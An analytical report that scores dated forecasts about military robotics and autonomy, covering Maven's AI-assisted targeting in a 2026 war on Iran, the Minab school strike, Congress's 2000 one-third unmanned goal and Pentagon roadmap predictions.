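### Maven in the war on Iran

The largest recent change came in software that helps people choose targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel used the Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours of attacking Iran on February 28, 2026. Maven supports targeting but is not an autonomous weapon.

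The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage for possible militant hideouts. The software company Palantir has since turned it into a much broader system. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other intelligence into one picture of the battlefield. It can list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. It then identifies the unit best placed to strike and suggests weapons and a line of attack. After the strike, it can use damage reports to produce a new list within minutes. Officers choose from these options by clicking on a screen.

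Large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, do part of this work, but accounts of their role differ. Anthropic's Claude became part of Maven in late 2024. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) describes Claude as an additional layer of reasoning inside Maven. According to Klare, the government has since barred Anthropic from military work because the company refused to support autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon also used Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company, in Maven for operations against Iran, according to a government legal brief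 reported in Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk’s Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*.

The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the campaign, or about 340 a day. They included more than 2,000 command sites, 1,500 air defense targets and 1,450 industrial ones. The totals don't show how many of these targets Maven had proposed. Planners had presumably prepared many of the first day's 1,000 targets before the war, so dividing 24 hours by 1,000, which gives about a minute and a half, doesn't measure how much attention each target got.

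Nevertheless, the software made the work much faster. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, according to the Washington Institute. By July he was reportedly telling the White House that his target list was mostly exhausted, but the war was still going on in November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. He also warned that officers had very little time to check whether each target was legitimate.

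Israel had used similar software in Gaza for years, including a system called Lavender, so the Iran war was not the first in which software proposed many targets. But the war did show clearly that the US military routinely uses software to support targeting in war.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. A UN fact-finding mission also reported 157 deaths, 123 of them children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168. Keaten (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, that the mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime.

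The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. In March an unnamed official told Michigan Public (2026) that a preliminary assessment had found the US at fault and that a formal investigation had begun. The Pentagon had not released the findings by late November. Most of what follows therefore comes from people who spoke to reporters about an unpublished inquiry, and some of them may have wanted to protect the software, the officers or themselves.

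Their accounts agree that the error began with outdated US databases. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the databases still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Drawing on a Bloomberg investigation, Chennamkulath (2026) reports in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* that satellite images had for years shown walls and separate entrances dividing the school from the base, as well as a playground and sports markings. An analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but the Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that the note never reached the people who chose the targets because their systems were not connected.

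Maven's part in this mistake is disputed. Officials told the *New York Times* in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused it, and blamed "human error in wartime". Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported the same view from its own sources. In October David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a human had made the final decision, but he did not claim to know the inquiry's findings.

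Bloomberg's sources described a larger role for the software, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). They said that Maven had used the outdated entry and recommended the school for attack on the first day, and that some staff at US Central Command had trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack.

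These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People failed to update the database, Maven recommended a target based on the outdated data, and other people approved it. Their approval was a weak check because comparing the recommendation with the same database would not have revealed the error. Semafor noted that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared recent satellite photographs with older ones.

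It is harder to know whether the missiles would have hit the school without Maven. The wrong entry was several years old, and planners working by hand from the same records could have chosen the same building. American forces had made deadly identification errors long before they had such software. In 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. But slower work might have left time for someone to look at a recent photograph. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that merely copies existing procedures can speed up this kind of error. This seems the most plausible account of Maven's part, but the published evidence does not prove it.

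Critics also cite Maven's accuracy. Air Force Times reported that, in Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in poor weather and other bad conditions. These figures matter for any proposal to let the software attack by itself. They have little bearing on Minab, where the fault appears to have been in a written record rather than in how software interpreted an image. They also predate the Iran war by about two years.

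Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and now uses AI more to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The new checks might catch an outdated entry if they use recent images.

For the predictions scored here, the Minab strike counts as a failure of targeting support. People had approved the location, and the cruise missiles that flew there did not have to tell a school from a barracks. The strike is therefore poor evidence about whether an autonomous weapon could do so, but much better evidence on claims that human approval would become a formality.

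### When each function crossed each threshold

The dates below are the earliest the evidence supports. An asterisk marks a date or status that is disputed or that depends on an interested party's word.

| Function | Demonstrated | Fielded | Widely used in war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun or launcher automatically shoots at incoming missiles or rockets | By 1980 | 1980 (Phalanx) | By 2023 (Trophy in Gaza) |
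| Munition searches for and attacks radars | By the 1990s | 1990s (Harpy) | 2020 (Azerbaijan)* |
| Warheads pick vehicles within a group that a person chose | By the 1990s | 1990s | Not established; first combat use in 2003 |
| Sentry gun fires at people by its own decision | By 2007 (SGR-A1)* | Not established | No |
| Small drone follows and hits a target that a person picked | By the early 2010s | Early 2010s (Switchblade) | By 2025 (Ukraine), on a minority of drones |
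| Drone finds and attacks people or vehicles that no person picked | 2020 (Kargu-2)* | 2020 (Kargu-2)*, 2023 (Saker Scout)*, 2025 (V2U)* | Not established |
| Ground robot works in combat under remote control | Before 2024 | By 2024 (Ukraine) | By 2025 (Ukraine), mostly for supply and evacuation |
| Ground robot chooses and attacks its own targets | Not established | Not established | No |
| Uncrewed jet shoots down an aircraft in a planned test | 2025 (Kızılelma, MQ-28) | China's GJ-11 possibly in service, but without a known air-to-air role* | No |
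| Software proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve | By 2017 (Project Maven) | By 2017 | By 2023 (Israel in Gaza), 2026 (United States in Iran) |

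## The US Congress's target of one-third unmanned by 2010 and 2015

The sample begins with a target the US Congress set for the armed forces in 2000, that a third of certain aircraft should be unmanned by 2010 and a third of certain ground vehicles by 2015. The forces missed both deadlines and had still not reached either share by December 2026. Meanwhile, they bought thousands of drones and ground robots of types the target did not cover.

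### The wording of section 220

Congress set the target in section 220 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2001, *Public Law 106–398*, which became law on October 30, 2000. The act adopts the text of a separate bill, *HR 5408*, which made it "a goal of the Armed Forces" to field unmanned, remotely controlled technology. The goal was for "one-third of the aircraft in the operational deep strike force aircraft fleet" to be unmanned by 2010, and "one-third of the operational ground combat vehicles" by 2015. Deep strike aircraft attack targets far inside enemy territory.

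The definitions make the target much narrower than it sounds. The deep-strike fleet consisted of the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft the Air Force planned to have in 2010, plus at least 30 unmanned combat aircraft able to get through working air defenses. The Air Force then owned about 70 F-117s and B-2s, so if it kept them all, it would need about 35 unmanned aircraft to make up a third of the combined fleet. The ground vehicles included only those the Army would buy through Future Combat Systems (FCS), its program to replace its tanks and other armored vehicles, and not the tanks it already had.

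An unmanned aircraft or vehicle counted toward the target if the armed forces could recover and reuse it, whether it was autonomous, semi-autonomous or remotely controlled. The armed forces could therefore have met the target, which writers on armed robots often cite, without any autonomous weapons. The recovery rule also excluded cruise missiles. Kent Kresa, the chief executive of the aircraft maker Northrop Grumman, pointed out in an article reprinted in the Congressional Record (2000) that cruise missiles had carried out 72% of the strikes in a four-day campaign against Iraq in 1998. The United States had far more cruise missiles than stealth aircraft, so if cruise missiles had counted, the aircraft half of the target would have been met on the day it became law.

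Congress reserved $100 million for joint programs between the military services and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), and required a report on schedules and costs by January 31, 2001. It set no penalty for missing the goal. The Senate's version had included more money; according to a press release from the Senate Armed Services Committee (2000), the committee wanted to add $246.3 million.

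### Senator Warner's reasons

The idea came from John Warner, a Virginia Republican who chaired that committee. He explained it in an interview published in Government Executive's *Senate chairman pushes unmanned warfare* (2000). No American had died in combat in the 1999 air war over Kosovo, and Warner believed the public would never again accept losses like those of Korea or Vietnam. He therefore wanted machines to take over the most dangerous missions. He also hoped that advanced equipment would attract recruits who wanted technical skills.

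Warner expected the services to resist. James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, had told him that the Air Force opposed stealth technology in the 1970s simply because it belonged to DARPA. Warner conceded that his dates "are a challenge", and said that someone like him occasionally had to fire a shotgun "into the heavens to get somebody's attention". Inside Defense reported that at a budget hearing he had asked for a third of all tactical aircraft and ground combat vehicles to be unmanned within ten years. The two versions differ in the types of aircraft and one of the dates but use the same fraction, which suggests that he chose a third as a round number and not as an estimate of what engineers could deliver.

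Kresa, whose company built unmanned aircraft and stood to gain, called Congress's goals "reasonable aspirations" and thought old habits might be a greater obstacle than technology. Paul Hoeper, who was in charge of buying the Army's weapons, told *National Journal* that developing unmanned ground vehicles by 2015 would not be a problem, but using them well in battle would be difficult. Boeing's chief executive, Philip Condit, also expected the technology to come quickly, but he doubted that the Pentagon could afford to produce it in quantity while paying for three new crewed jets.

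### From a goal to a mandate

People described the target in broader or stronger terms as they repeated it. *Warplanes* (Cole, 2000), a short news item from March 2000, already reported that Warner was calling for a third of all aircraft and vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. *Senators Love Robots* (2006), on the website Military.com, described the goal as a third of all military vehicles, in the air and on the ground. Lin and colleagues (2008) called the two shares deadlines, and Singer (2009) wrote in *Military Robots and the Laws of War* that Warner had moved to "mandate" them. By 2020, the government technology site FedScoop was describing a goal for 30% of all Army vehicles to be driverless.

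None of these writers mentioned the stealth bombers or the link to FCS, and several made the goal sound broader or more binding than it was. Someone who read in 2008 that Congress had set a deadline for robotic vehicles could reasonably have expected the military to field them.

People who followed the programs were less hopeful. The Military.com item says that nobody had expected the goal to be met, but Kresa's and Hoeper's statements show that this is an exaggeration. In October 2006, however, O'Rourke (2006), a specialist at the Congressional Research Service, told Congress in *Unmanned Vehicles for U.S. Naval Forces* that the Navy's combat drone and the Marines' armed ground robot "will likely fall far short" of the goals. Unlike section 220, this was a forecast. It looked four years ahead for aircraft and nine for ground vehicles, and it was true by both dates. It was also much easier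 to make than it would have been in 2000, because by 2006 neither program was close to producing anything in quantity.

### The aircraft half

Work on an unmanned strike aircraft had started before Warner's initiative. FlightGlobal reported on a $125 million demonstration by DARPA and the Air Force, with a first flight planned for early 2001. Boeing's X-45A made that flight in May 2002, more than a year late, and dropped a guided bomb in a 2004 test.

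In December 2002 the Pentagon decided to merge the Air Force and Navy programs into one, the Joint Unmanned Combat Air System. It moved management from DARPA to a joint office in October 2005 and four months later turned it into a Navy program. The Air Force pursued a new bomber instead. By O'Rourke's figures, Congress gave the Navy $189.2 million for the aircraft for fiscal 2007, at least $50 million less than the Navy had requested. In the same weeks, Congress ordered the Pentagon to report on progress toward the 2010 and 2015 goals.

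The Navy chose Northrop Grumman's X-47B in 2007. It first flew in February 2011, after the 2010 deadline. In 2013 it took off from the aircraft carrier USS *George H.W. Bush* and landed on it. Landing on a carrier is among the hardest things a Navy pilot does, and software flew this landing while people on the ship supervised. But the company built only two of these aircraft, and neither ever carried a weapon.

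The Navy had planned a successor that would scout and strike. In 2016 the Pentagon changed the plan to a tanker, the MQ-25 Stingray, partly because crewed fighters were spending many of their flights refueling each other. The Stingray is unmanned, but it is meant to extend the range of crewed aircraft, so even a large fleet would not count toward the section 220 target.

Condit's forecast fits this history best. Engineers showed within about 13 years that an unmanned jet could drop a bomb and land on a ship, but the services never agreed to buy one for deep strike. After September 2001 they also had a more urgent use for drones. According to *Thinking About the U.S. Military's Next Generation UAS Force* (2013), a study for the Pentagon, the growth since then had been in relatively affordable surveillance aircraft for places where the enemy had little ability to shoot them down. A Predator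 was well suited to watching a road in Afghanistan but would not have survived over a country with modern air defenses.

### The ground half

The Department of Defense's budget justification for DARPA (2001) described the Future Combat System (FCS) as a light set of "inhabited and uninhabited" ground systems. By 2006 the program had grown to 18 manned and unmanned systems joined by a communications network, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Future Combat System (FCS)* (2006) noted that even the Army called it high-risk. FCS was meant to replace the Abrams tank and the Bradley infantry fighting vehicle. A DARPA budget document projected the first fully equipped unit for 2014.

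The program, as planned, would have exceeded the target. Each brigade was to have 330 unmanned vehicles by 2015, 52% of the total, and 300 manned ones. But the unmanned machines ranged from an armed six-wheeled vehicle to a scouting robot that a soldier could carry, and only some of them were combat vehicles in the ordinary sense.

In April 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced that he would cancel the crewed vehicles, and the Pentagon ended the whole FCS program that June. Gates objected mainly that the designs relied on good information to keep light vehicles from being hit, and did not reflect what roadside bombs had done to American vehicles in Iraq and Afghanistan. His objection concerned the crewed vehicles, but ending FCS also ended the program through which the Army was to buy the unmanned ones. The Army kept a few of the robots and dropped the armed one in 2011. The Marines'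 armed robot, the Gladiator, which O'Rourke had listed for delivery in 2009, never entered service.

The Army tried again in the late 2010s with the Robotic Combat Vehicle, an armed machine that soldiers would control from another vehicle. It planned three sizes, let soldiers try prototypes, and then narrowed the program to the lightest. In 2025 it halted this program too before production, partly because of the price, and began looking for a cheaper alternative.

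As the 2015 deadline approached, Heidi Shyu, the Army's acquisition chief, attributed the miss to high cost and technical difficulty. Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet 'Specific' Roles, Official Says* quotes her calling the target "pretty aggressive." The article dates her remarks to April 21 but gives no year. She almost certainly spoke in 2014 or 2015, because she ran Army acquisition from June 2011 to January 2016 and April 21 fell on a weekend in 2012 and 2013.

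Shyu's explanation is plausible but incomplete. Driving off-road was still hard for machines in 2020, when Margarita Konaev, a researcher at Georgetown University, told FedScoop that the technical challenges were especially significant in ground operations. Cost was also a real obstacle. But Shyu was speaking for the Army, which had missed the target, and she attributed the failure to the target itself. The Pentagon's decision to end FCS mattered at least as much, since after 2009 the Army had no program that could have delivered the vehicles on time.

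### Working out the two shares

Scoring the one-third target requires both the number of unmanned machines and the size of the whole fleet. The act refers to "fielding", so a machine counts here once it has been fielded.

For aircraft, both the manned and unmanned counts are available. The Air Force retired the F-117 in 2008 and lost a B-2 in a crash the same year, which left 20 B-2s in 2010. There is no public evidence that it had any unmanned combat aircraft that could get through working air defenses. The RQ-170, which the Air Force acknowledged in 2009, was a stealthy reconnaissance drone and is not known to carry weapons. The Predator and the Reaper were armed but not stealthy. The unmanned share was therefore zero, unless the Air Force had such aircraft in secret.

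The unmanned share of ground vehicles cannot be calculated as Congress defined it, because the target covered only combat vehicles bought through FCS, and the Army never fielded any. A scorer can instead use all of the Army's combat vehicles, which is probably what most readers of the target had in mind. In 2015 the Army had thousands of tanks and other armored fighting vehicles, and no unmanned ones in regular service.

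| Part of the target | Unmanned | Crewed | Share | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-strike aircraft, 2010 | None known | 20 B-2s | 0% | False |
| Ground combat vehicles bought through FCS, 2015 | None | None | Undefined | False, because the Army fielded none |
| All Army ground combat vehicles, 2015 | None in regular service | Thousands | 0% | False |

Neither half of the target counts as "true but later". The uncrewed jets the US Air Force is now testing are meant mainly to accompany fighters, and the Army has no unmanned combat vehicle in production. These verdicts do not count against Warner as a forecaster, because he never said he expected the forces to meet the target.

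### The robots that Congress did not count

The US military missed the targets, but its use of robots grew quickly. According to Singer, the force that invaded Iraq in 2003 had no robots on the ground. There were 150 in the country by the end of 2004, 2,400 a year later and about 12,000 by the end of 2008. The US drone fleet also grew, reaching 5,331 aircraft by 2008.

Most of the ground robots were small, and soldiers drove them by remote control. The PackBot, one of the two main types, weighed 42 pounds and cost just under $150,000. Bomb-disposal teams sent it ahead to examine a suspicious object and take it apart with a gripper. At the peak in 2006, insurgents made nearly 2,000 attacks a month with homemade bombs, which caused 40% of American deaths in the war. The demand for robots came from those bombs and had little to do with section 220. Armed ground robots remained extremely rare.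 The Army sent three of one model, SWORDS, to Iraq in 2007.

The aircraft half of the target would have been met under a broader measure. By early 2012 the US armed forces had about 7,500 drones and 10,800 crewed aircraft, so about two in five of their aircraft were unmanned. Military.com's looser version of the goal, a third of all military vehicles by 2015, had therefore been met for aircraft three years early. However, more than 5,000 of those drones were Ravens, camera planes that weigh about four pounds and are launched by hand. Because this count treats a Raven as equal to a B-2 bomber, it is a poor measure of how much of the fighting unmanned aircraft do.

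Congress's measure had a different weakness, because a share depends on the crewed fleet as well as the unmanned one. The Air Force would have needed about 35 unmanned aircraft to reach one-third in 2000, but only ten once the F-117s were gone and 20 B-2s remained. It could have come closer to the target simply by retiring bombers. On the ground, Congress tied the share to vehicles that did not yet exist, so when one program was cancelled, the share could not be measured.

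The target would have been missed even with a better measure. The armed forces had no unmanned stealth bombers or robotic tanks in service, so a goal of a tenth, or of five machines of each kind, would also have failed. Section 220 was wrong as a forecast that machines would replace crews in the bombers and tanks of 2015, but it was right as a sign that the armed forces would soon own a great many robots, although not the kinds Warner had asked for. His stated purpose was to keep people out of the most dangerous missions, which the PackBot partly achieved by approaching bombs in place of soldiers.

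## Dated forecasts in military roadmaps and by senior officers

Congress set two deadlines in section 220 but did not say how the armed forces should meet them. Military planners and their advisers wrote plans, often called roadmaps, for what unmanned machines the forces should have and roughly when. Eleven of their statements, made between 2000 and 2009, are dated and clear enough to score. Of the nine whose dates have passed, three were true by then, including two that predicted slow progress on autonomous ground vehicles. The other six each gave a year for a new machine, and none came fully true on time.

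### How a roadmap gets its dates

The Department of Defense issued a roadmap about every two years, each covering the next 25 years. The stated main aim of the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Roadmap 2005-2030* (2005) was to guide the services toward a "logical, systematic migration" of missions to unmanned aircraft. It listed nine broad goals, named the services responsible for each, and included tables of the president's funding requests. It shows what officials expected, but they wrote it mainly to coordinate spending.

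The Air Force described its own method in more detail in its Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan for 2009 to 2047. The service's civilian and military heads approved the plan on June 23, 2009, according to the US Air Force's *Air Force leaders roll out UAS flight plan* (2009). Its planners worked in five steps:

- They listed the missions that drones might perform.
- They compared these with known gaps in what the Air Force could do.
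- They ranked the gaps by how much commanders wanted them filled and how likely drones were to help.
- They grouped the necessary equipment, training and policy changes into packages spread over several decades.
- They estimated the time and money that the earlier packages would take, and briefed senior leaders on what to do first.

The planners estimated how long things would take only in the last step, and they did not do so for the distant packages. They also started from ten assumptions, including that industry would deliver the technology in time and that the Air Force could afford the plan. A forecaster would have had to investigate both. The plan's later dates therefore describe what the Air Force would have if nothing went wrong.

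Such dates also help to win funding. Garamone (2013) noted in *DOD Looks 25 Years Ahead in Unmanned Vehicle Roadmap* that the 2013 roadmap was a report to Congress, which votes on the defense budget. In the roadmap, the Department of Defense argued that the services should turn machines bought in a hurry for Iraq and Afghanistan into programs of record, which have a regular place in the budget. A machine due in 40 years is a weak reason to spend money now, so planners may prefer a date early enough to justify next year's request, even if they expect the machine to arrive later.

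Even short-term dates slipped. Air Force planners wanted a Reaper drone to demonstrate automatic takeoff and landing by September 2010, if they could find the money. The manufacturer, General Atomics, reported success in 2012. The roadmaps ran late too. The Pentagon released its 2007 edition in December of that year (Gilmore, 2007, *Report Reflects Future for Military's Unmanned Systems*). Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the next edition was due in January 2009, but it came out in April.

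The final year of a roadmap marks the end of its planning period and is not a forecast. The 2005, 2007 and 2013 editions each covered 25 years, ending in 2030, 2032 and 2038. The Air Force's Flight Plan ended in 2047, and Gilmore reports in *Unmanned aircraft take on increased importance* that General William Fraser, the service's vice chief of staff, called it a template for how the Air Force would look on its 100th anniversary. The US Air Force's *RPA Vector* (2014) replaced the plan less than five years later and ended in 2038. The end date moved nine years earlier only because the Air Force had adopted a 25-year span, not because it had concluded that the technology would arrive sooner.

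### What the Army Science Board expected after 2015

In 2000 a panel of the Army Science Board, which advises the Secretary of the Army, studied what ground forces might look like between 2015 and 2025. Douglas, Schroeder and colleagues (2001) published the results in *Technical and Tactical Opportunities for Revolutionary Advances*. They asked which technologies could reach readiness level 7, a prototype working in realistic operating conditions, by fiscal 2006, when the Army planned to begin full development of Future Combat Systems (FCS).

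The panel rated semi-autonomous ground vehicles, for jobs such as carrying supplies, as a moderate technical risk. It rated autonomous ones as a high risk, because engineers still had to work out how to combine data from several sensors, process the signals and write the control software. The panel expected these vehicles to mature after 2006.

That forecast was correct. In October 2005 five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile desert race organized by DARPA. But DARPA had marked the route with satellite coordinates, and the vehicles did not have to fight or face enemy fire. A year later, no autonomous combat vehicle had reached level 7. The panel's caution is also more credible because several members worked for arms makers, including Lockheed Martin and United Defense, which stood to gain from optimism about robots.

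The panel recommended fielding autonomous ground vehicles "as soon after FY2012 as feasible and affordable". This is too vague to score, because any later year would fit the wording as well as 2012 would.

Douglas and colleagues made a firmer forecast about America's enemies, writing that after 2015 drones would be "widely available and incorporated into surveillance and targeting". Russian forces and their allies were already using drones to direct artillery in eastern Ukraine in 2014, and the Islamic State used shop-bought quadcopters extensively around Mosul in 2016 and 2017. The forecast was true at the highest threshold, wide use in war. It did not require autonomy, since a person could fly the drone and choose what to shell.

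### Four ground robots, from 2005 to 2025

The most carefully derived dates appear in the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002). The Army had asked a committee of the council for reasonable milestones, but it had not yet decided what its robots should do. The committee therefore made up four examples and specified what each would need:

- The Searcher, due in fiscal 2005, was a small robot that an operator would drive through buildings and tunnels. It would map its surroundings and detect people, including people lying down.
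- The Donkey, due in fiscal 2009, would carry supplies for a small unit. It would follow a leader or find its own way to a place a soldier had chosen, and avoid obstacles off-road at 40 kilometers an hour.
- The Wingman, due in fiscal 2015, would accept a mission and carry it out without further guidance, about as well as a similar crewed vehicle. It would travel at up to 100 kilometers an hour and distinguish friendly from enemy vehicles.
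- The Hunter-Killer, due in fiscal 2025, was a team of robots that would find and attack the enemy together. It would be able to identify noncombatants, travel at 120 kilometers an hour and wait on standby for 30 days.

The committee divided the work into ten areas, such as perception, navigation and power. Its dates for each robot are estimates of when the technology in each area would reach readiness level 6, meaning that someone had demonstrated it in a relevant environment. The committee then put the robots in order so that each could reuse the work done for the one before. For simpler, entry-level vehicles, it allowed two more years to combine the parts and test the result.

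The National Research Council committee also tried to correct for tests held in easy conditions. It explained that a technology could look advanced in good weather, on known ground, with the difficult obstacles removed and no enemy interference, but be much less ready for a battlefield. It therefore lowered its ratings, which pushed its dates back.

Nevertheless, the committee called the dates optimistic. They depended on the Army knowing from the start what it wanted the Hunter-Killer to do, and on engineers closing every gap on time, including those the committee rated difficult and risky. In early 2002, an Army task force gave similar dates: 2009 for a semi-autonomous vehicle and 2025 for a networked autonomous one. But the committee's chair and three other members sat on the task force, so its agreement is little additional evidence for the dates.

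The Searcher forecast is partly true. By 2005, soldiers were using ground robots in Iraq and Afghanistan. This went far beyond a demonstration, but the robots were simpler than the Searcher, because operators drove them by video and they did not map buildings or look for people by themselves.

The Donkey forecast came true about two years late, on a generous reading. After experiments in 2002 and 2003, the Army did not expect complete prototypes of its FCS ground robots until fiscal 2008 or 2009. The closest match was a Lockheed Martin cargo vehicle that could follow a soldier or drive to a chosen point. The Army sent several to Afghanistan for a trial in 2011. Robots have since taken over much of this work in Ukraine, where Robot Today's *FUTURE WARFARE* reports that they carry up to 90% of the supplies going to the city of Pokrovsk. People usually drive these robots by remote control, so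 robotic resupply became routine without the autonomy the committee thought it would need.

The forecast date for the Wingman was wrong. DARPA has funded some of the best work on autonomous off-road driving, and in tests in Texas in 2023 its vehicles drove themselves over unfamiliar ground at up to about 50 kilometers an hour, half the speed the committee specified. They had no combat mission. Ukraine's armed robots do some of the work intended for the Wingman, and one reportedly held a frontline position for 45 days, but operators control them.

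The Hunter-Killer date was also wrong. Fiscal 2025 ended in September 2025, and by December 2026 there was no public evidence that a team of ground robots had found and attacked an enemy by itself, even in a realistic test.

The committee's dates depended on the Army paying for a sequence of robots, which it did not do after the Pentagon ended FCS in 2009. That is a good reason not to blame the committee too harshly. The dates should still be scored, because the committee presented them as reasonable milestones for planning, and a forecast could never be wrong if every broken assumption cancelled it. Lack of money also does not fully explain the misses. Car and technology companies spent tens of billions of dollars on driverless vehicles after 2009, and machines still could not cross rough country at the speeds the committee specified.

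The committee also wrote that total autonomy in robotic vehicles was unlikely "even in the far term", which it defined elsewhere as 2016 to 2025. That forecast was correct. The committee added that the Army should not aim for total autonomy anyway, because robots ought to work in teams with soldiers. A reader in 2002 who looked only at the timeline would have expected autonomous robot teams by 2025, but the surrounding text gave reason for doubt.

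### Drones in place of fighter pilots

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Combat Without Fighter Pilots?*, a graph on page 74 of the 2005 roadmap showed unmanned aircraft starting to do the work of F-14, F-15 and F-16 fighters between 2020 and 2025. They would complement the newer F/A-22 and F/A-18E/F between 2025 and 2030. The magazine noted that most people had thought unmanned air combat was much further away. In November 2005, the magazine's *Will We Have an Unmanned Armada?* said some drones might become "near-sentient robots" within two decades.

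If a demonstration is enough, the 2020 date was too late. In December 2002, almost three years before the roadmap came out, a Predator armed with Stinger missiles fired at an Iraqi MiG-25, which shot the Predator down. In a 2017 test, a Reaper destroyed a small target drone with an air-to-air missile. Both aircraft were remotely piloted, but as the magazine described the graph, its forecast applied to any unmanned aircraft.

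The wording "do the work of" F-15s and F-16s suggests aircraft in regular service, so the forecast should count as correct only if such aircraft were fielded. It fails by that standard because the US Air Force's new uncrewed jets were still in testing when the forecast period ended. A later report to Congress by Sayler and DeVine still listed air-to-air combat among the missions that drones "could" take over from crewed aircraft.

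Something like the forecast did happen in Ukraine. By 2025 crews there were bringing down Russian attack drones, a job the country's F-16s also do, by ramming them with small, cheap interceptor drones. The roadmap's forecast was about American combat aircraft, so this doesn't change the verdict. It is another case of unmanned machines taking over part of a job in a form the planners had not expected.

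The prediction for 2025 to 2030 is not yet due but looks more likely to come true. The Air Force intends its new jets to accompany crewed fighters, which is close to what "complement" means, and hopes to have them in service before 2030.

The Pentagon's plans for using drones to attack air defenses became less definite between 2005 and 2007. An earlier roadmap from the Office of the Secretary of Defense had suggested that combat drones could take over this dangerous mission from crewed F-16s and EA-6s. The first of the office's nine goals in 2005 was to develop a joint combat drone for the mission, but the Pentagon broke up the joint program about six months later. When the 2007 roadmap appeared, DefenceTalk reported that Dyke Weatherington, a senior Pentagon official for unmanned aircraft, said artificial intelligence research "may one day" produce autonomous, "thinking" systems for the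 mission. His prediction has no date and is too vague to score.

### The Air Force's plan for 2047

The Flight Plan's nearest large milestone was 2020. By then the Air Force wanted a medium-sized drone to succeed the Reaper, with more autonomy and a common airframe that could carry different equipment for different missions. It had already begun studying a successor, the MQ-X, which it expected to have some of these features. It dropped the MQ-X in 2012 and was still flying Reapers in 2020.

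The 2020 milestone was therefore missed, and it still had not been met by December 2026. General Atomics' YFQ-42A, an uncrewed jet now in testing, resembles the idea because the company builds several designs around a shared core. But it is meant to accompany fighters rather than replace the Reaper, and it was not yet in regular service.

The Air Force's 2009 plan, which ran to 2047, described three successive versions of the medium drone. Only the last would defend against enemy aircraft, and the plan gave no date for it. A graph in the 2005 roadmap had put drones in air combat by 2020 to 2025. If the new jets enter service around 2029, they will take on that role nine years after the graph's earliest date.

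In its best-known passage, the Flight Plan predicted that artificial intelligence would let aircraft make combat decisions within legal and policy limits, "without necessarily requiring human input". Engadget's *US Air Force says decision-making attack drones will be here by 2047* (2009) quoted this sentence and mentioned that people would be able to override the drones, but the headline presented the plan's final year as the date the drones would arrive. The Air Force had described what technology would make possible, and had made the use of such drones depend on decisions by political leaders.

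The prediction is not yet due. Acting within legal limits includes recognizing who and what may be attacked, which was not tested when software flew an F-16 in mock dogfights against a known opponent. A generous scorer could still call the prediction true already because of those dogfights. Aerospace America wrote that autonomy in civil, commercial and military aviation moved from experiment to operational use in 2025. Most of that progress was in flying aircraft rather than deciding what to attack.

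The planners also predicted that by 2047 technology would shorten the whole cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting to microseconds or nanoseconds. Nanoseconds are physically impossible if the cycle includes observing a distant target, because a radar echo from an aircraft one mile away takes about 11 microseconds (11,000 nanoseconds) to return. A computer might make its part of the decision that fast, but the prediction covered the whole cycle.

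### Eleven statements scored

An asterisk marks a verdict that depends on a generous reading.

| Statement | Made by | Date named | Threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemies will widely use drones for surveillance and targeting | Douglas and colleagues, 2001 | After 2015 | Wide use | True by the date |
| Autonomous ground vehicles will mature only after FCS development begins | Douglas and colleagues, 2001 | Fiscal 2006 | Readiness level 7 | True by the date |
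| Searcher: a remotely driven robot that maps buildings and detects people | National Research Council, 2002 | Fiscal 2005 | Readiness level 6 | Partly true |
| Donkey: a supply robot that follows soldiers or finds its own way | National Research Council, 2002 | Fiscal 2009 | Readiness level 6 | True but later (2011)* |
| Wingman: a vehicle that carries out missions without further guidance | National Research Council, 2002 | Fiscal 2015 | Readiness level 6 | False |
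| Hunter-Killer: a robot team that finds and attacks the enemy | National Research Council, 2002 | Fiscal 2025 | Readiness level 6 | False |
| Total autonomy in robotic vehicles is unlikely | National Research Council, 2002 | 2016–2025 | Demonstration | True by the date |
| Drones start doing the work of F-15s and F-16s in air combat | Office of the Secretary of Defense, 2005 | 2020–2025 | Fielding | False |
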